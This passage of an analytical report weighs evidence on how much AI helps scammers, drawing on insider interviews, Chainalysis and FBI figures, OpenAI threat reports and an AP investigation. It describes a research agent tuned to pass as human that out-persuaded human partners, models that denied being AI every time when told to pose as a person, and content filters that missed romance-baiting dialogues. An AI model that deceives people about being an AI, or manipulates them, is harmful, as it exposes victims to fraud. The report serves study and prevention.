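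The programme includes privacy courses, an updated guide to AI and a video, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT to Spot Scams* (2025), in which Stubbs explains common warning signs and how to ask ChatGPT about a suspicious message. The video had about 9,900 views on OpenAI's training site roughly a year after its release. AARP may have reached more people through its own channels, but view counts don't show how many viewers went on to check a message.

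On 2 December 2025 OpenAI became a Foundation Member of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that brings together governments, companies and consumer groups. In March 2026 the alliance launched Scam.org, a free service in more than 50 languages that assesses suspicious messages, websites, calls and offers. It uses OpenAI's models together with information on known threats from security companies such as Malwarebytes and ScamAdviser. That information could help because, according to Topcuoglu and colleagues, chatbots have no built-in knowledge of whether a particular link is dangerous. The alliance's launch announcement does not include an error rate for the service.

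By then OpenAI was emphasizing the ratio less. Its February 2026 chapters on scams neither repeat nor update the figure, and in the launch announcement from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2026), Stubbs said only that "millions of people" use ChatGPT to stay safe from scams. Days after the launch, OpenAI and other companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at a summit in Vienna. Stubbs told Fox News that one of the accord's biggest benefits could be more information sharing about who the scammers are and how they operate.

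## Evidence since the report on how much AI adds to fraud

OpenAI called AI a "scaling and efficiency tool" for scammers but gave no figure for the gain. Academics, the FBI, journalists and a cryptocurrency-tracing company have since published evidence related to that gain. Most of it shows how scammers use AI, and little of it compares their results with and without AI.

### Interviews with insiders and a seven-day trial

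*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, December 2025), the most detailed study, draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, while others were team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages and write replies based on the chat so far. They were told to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

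This is better evidence of routine use than Reuters's few witnesses, but the 34 interviewees are not a random sample, because the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts.

In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff followed chat scripts to contact targets and win their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. AI could in principle do much of the scripted work, but Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the API. If that is right, a scam centre saves little by replacing coerced workers with AI, and gains more by using it to help them do things they otherwise couldn't, such as write fluent Spanish. The researchers expect this to change as API prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier.

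The researchers also tested whether AI could win people's trust. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. An ordinary chatbot would have been easy to spot because it answers instantly in long, perfect paragraphs, so the researchers made the agent delay its replies, make typos, remember earlier days and restart the conversation after a long silence.

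On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake trading platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%. Only 22 people finished the trial, so those figures represent roughly ten people and four. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. A few suspected it briefly, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

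Several features of the trial may have favoured the AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice and face beatings if they fail. The humans recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have preferred. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, and real targets have no obligation to keep chatting.

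The trial compared AI working alone with people working alone, whereas the insiders described people working with AI. Even a larger trial of this design would therefore not measure how much ChatGPT helps scammers as they now use it. That would require comparing scammers who have a chatbot with equally skilled scammers who have only a translation program. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the trial, and they could be more persuasive or more likely to refuse.

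Gressel and colleagues then tested safeguards. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied being AI every time when told to pose as a person. The researchers also ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and no filter correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's flagged 18.8%, but always for the wrong reason, such as labelling a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's filter caught 98% of fake tax demands, which contain open threats, but individual romance-baiting messages look harmless. OpenAI bans scammers partly by looking for patterns across many requests, which this test did not cover, so the result applies only to the filters.

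### The revenue of scams that buy AI tools

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that scams with visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without them. Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, submitted the testimony to a US Senate committee in January. The AI vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell language models and software for swapping faces or making deepfakes.

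Larger gangs may buy more tools of every kind, so the difference in revenue doesn't show that AI multiplies a scam's revenue by four and a half. According to the same testimony, scams that buy phishing kits are 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is unlikely to increase revenue that much. More likely, the buyers are professional operations and the comparison group contains many small or failed ones, and the same could be true of scams that use AI.

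The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis cannot see on the blockchain. The workers in KK Park who used the free version of ChatGPT would have made no payment to trace. If AI helps these scammers, the gap between the two groups understates its effect, while the difference in size between gangs exaggerates it. Chainalysis's figures don't show which error is larger.

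| | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven argues that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The daily figures support the first claim better than the second. Revenue and transfers are both about nine times higher for scams that paid AI vendors, which suggests that the typical transfer is about the same size in both groups. This is only a rough inference, because one figure is a median and the other an average. Chainalysis could better estimate how much AI adds by comparing the same scams' revenue before and after their first payment to an AI vendor.

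### "Date Bait" and the importance of advertising

In February 2026, OpenAI described a partly automated Cambodian dating scam, which it called "Date Bait". The scammers placed social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an API chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram.

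There, human operators and automated messages continued the conversation. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the target to complete increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing a "kill" value for each target, which was their estimate of how much they could take in a final payment. A chatbot opened the conversation and then people took over to get the money, much as the insiders had described to Gressel and colleagues. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

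OpenAI concluded that a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches people, regardless of how much AI it uses. In "Date Bait", the targeted ads seem to have been especially important. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in propaganda. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others.

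This is good evidence that AI-generated text does not make a scam succeed by itself, but weaker evidence that AI adds little, since OpenAI had no similar scam without AI to compare it with. ChatGPT also wrote the promotional text for the ads, and the chatbot could answer everyone who clicked on them, which would otherwise have required more staff. OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its models make little difference, though it admits that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

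Another Cambodian operation in the same report posed as law firms offering to recover money for scam victims. The operators mostly used ChatGPT for translation, but they also used it to forge documents, including a New York bar association membership card. A translation program could not have produced the forgeries, although someone with image-editing skills could have.

### AI in complaints to the FBI

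The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) included the bureau's first count of AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 22,364 in 2025, about 2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or about 4%.

These shares don't measure how much fraud involves AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI. Victims can rarely tell whether a scammer used ChatGPT to write a message, let alone to translate it, so the count probably misses most of the uses that OpenAI describes. For example, AI-related complaints accounted for only $19 million of the $929 million lost to romance scams, although every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. The count can also include fraud that didn't use AI, since the definition seems to cover fake investments that merely promised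 profits from AI trading.

The FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. As evidence, it cites the difference between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. This is plausible, but the difference alone doesn't establish it, because some of the scams behind the remaining losses may not have used AI.

The complaints can also give the impression that AI makes each scam more costly. The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints. Much of this difference, however, comes from the kinds of scam involved. Investment scams, which are especially expensive, made up at least 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Dividing losses by complaints within each category gives a less dramatic result:

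| Type of scam | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | about $145,000 | about $118,500 |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | about $30,400 | about $40,100 |

Victims of investment scams who mentioned AI lost somewhat more than average, and victims of romance scams who mentioned it lost less. Victims who noticed AI may also differ from those who didn't, for example because they saw a deepfake video rather than a translated text.

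### Scam software built on American models

In June 2026, the Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE published an investigation based on tens of thousands of leaked scam-centre files and interviews with about three dozen current and former scammers. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift.

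According to records he smuggled out, Koorimannil targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message. One person would still struggle to work in that many languages without machine translation. It is less clear how much of this reach depended on the newer AI models, because translation software and bulk messaging existed before ChatGPT.

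*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a non-profit that worked with AP, examines the market for the kind of software he used. One program, KT Smart Translation, connected to 14 messaging and social media platforms and translated more than 100 languages using services including ChatGPT and Google Translate. It also had a role-play chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A scammer could give the chatbot information about a profession, then ask for help sounding like someone in it.

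A second program, SCRM Champion, used OpenAI's API to suggest or send replies on 15 platforms from one screen. Its developers also wanted it to show whether a colleague had already contacted a target. A related product, CloudSeven, let managers watch workers' screens. It could connect to more than 20 AI models and providers, so users could switch if one company cut off access.

Di Girolamo found it easier to establish which features the programs had than how scammers used them. Encryption hid part of SCRM Champion's code, and it remained unclear which models, if any, CloudSeven used to monitor workers. At AP's request, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs found that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. Like Chainalysis's figures, this amount doesn't show how much the tools added to the buyers' earnings.

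AP found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law. Critics quoted by AP say AI companies and internet providers could do more to stop scammers but have little incentive to, because prevention costs money and they pay no penalty for failing. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State University, told AP that "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". The United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that allow financial penalties for companies that do too little, while the United States has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. Di Girolamo suggests that AI companies verify customers' identities before giving them access to an API.

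OpenAI and Google replied that they have robust programmes to stop scammers from abusing their tools, according to a summary of the findings by AP (2026). OpenAI also banned three accounts after AP shared information with it, which shows that its own monitoring had not yet stopped them.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a case that began with another tip, from WhatsApp. A network likely based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT for conversations and personas, and also generated forged passports, legal notices and a fake trading screen. OpenAI says organised criminals routinely combine several kinds of scam. AI may make this easier, but OpenAI does not compare the network with one that did not use AI. The users' conversations included references to individual victims losing thousands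 of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

### The disagreement over uplift

The argument that AI helps scammers only modestly rests on how little the scams themselves have changed. Scammers still need to reach people, win their trust and move the money, and AI does not remove the need for ads, phone numbers or bank accounts. Coerced labour is already cheap, and older software can already translate. OpenAI's case studies mostly fit this view, although OpenAI sees only part of what scammers do.

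Those who see a large gain point to staffing instead. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that networks used to need trained staff who spoke the victim's language, which limited how many people they could pursue at once. On this view, AI removed that limit but did not change how the scams deceive people. Koorimannil's workload supports the argument, as does the Burmese scammer who told Reuters that he could court dozens of targets at once. But if the main constraint is finding willing targets, faster conversation will add much less to fraud.

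Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Over the next three years they rose to $12.5 billion, $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. Annual growth was 64% and 49% in the first two years and has been between 21% and 33% since. This is evidence against a sudden surge caused by chatbots, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to fraud, because the figures cover all internet crime and growth might have slowed further without AI.

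A more cautious view is that nobody can yet measure how much AI adds to fraud. The trial by Gressel and colleagues made a controlled comparison, but it didn't involve real scammers. Chainalysis and the FBI used data on real losses, without a comparable group that didn't use AI. Bans might provide a better test. If investigators had already identified a network's cryptocurrency accounts when OpenAI banned it, they could check whether its income fell and how quickly it recovered. They would also need to know whether the scammers had switched to another model, and whether other companies had closed the scammers' messaging accounts at the same time.
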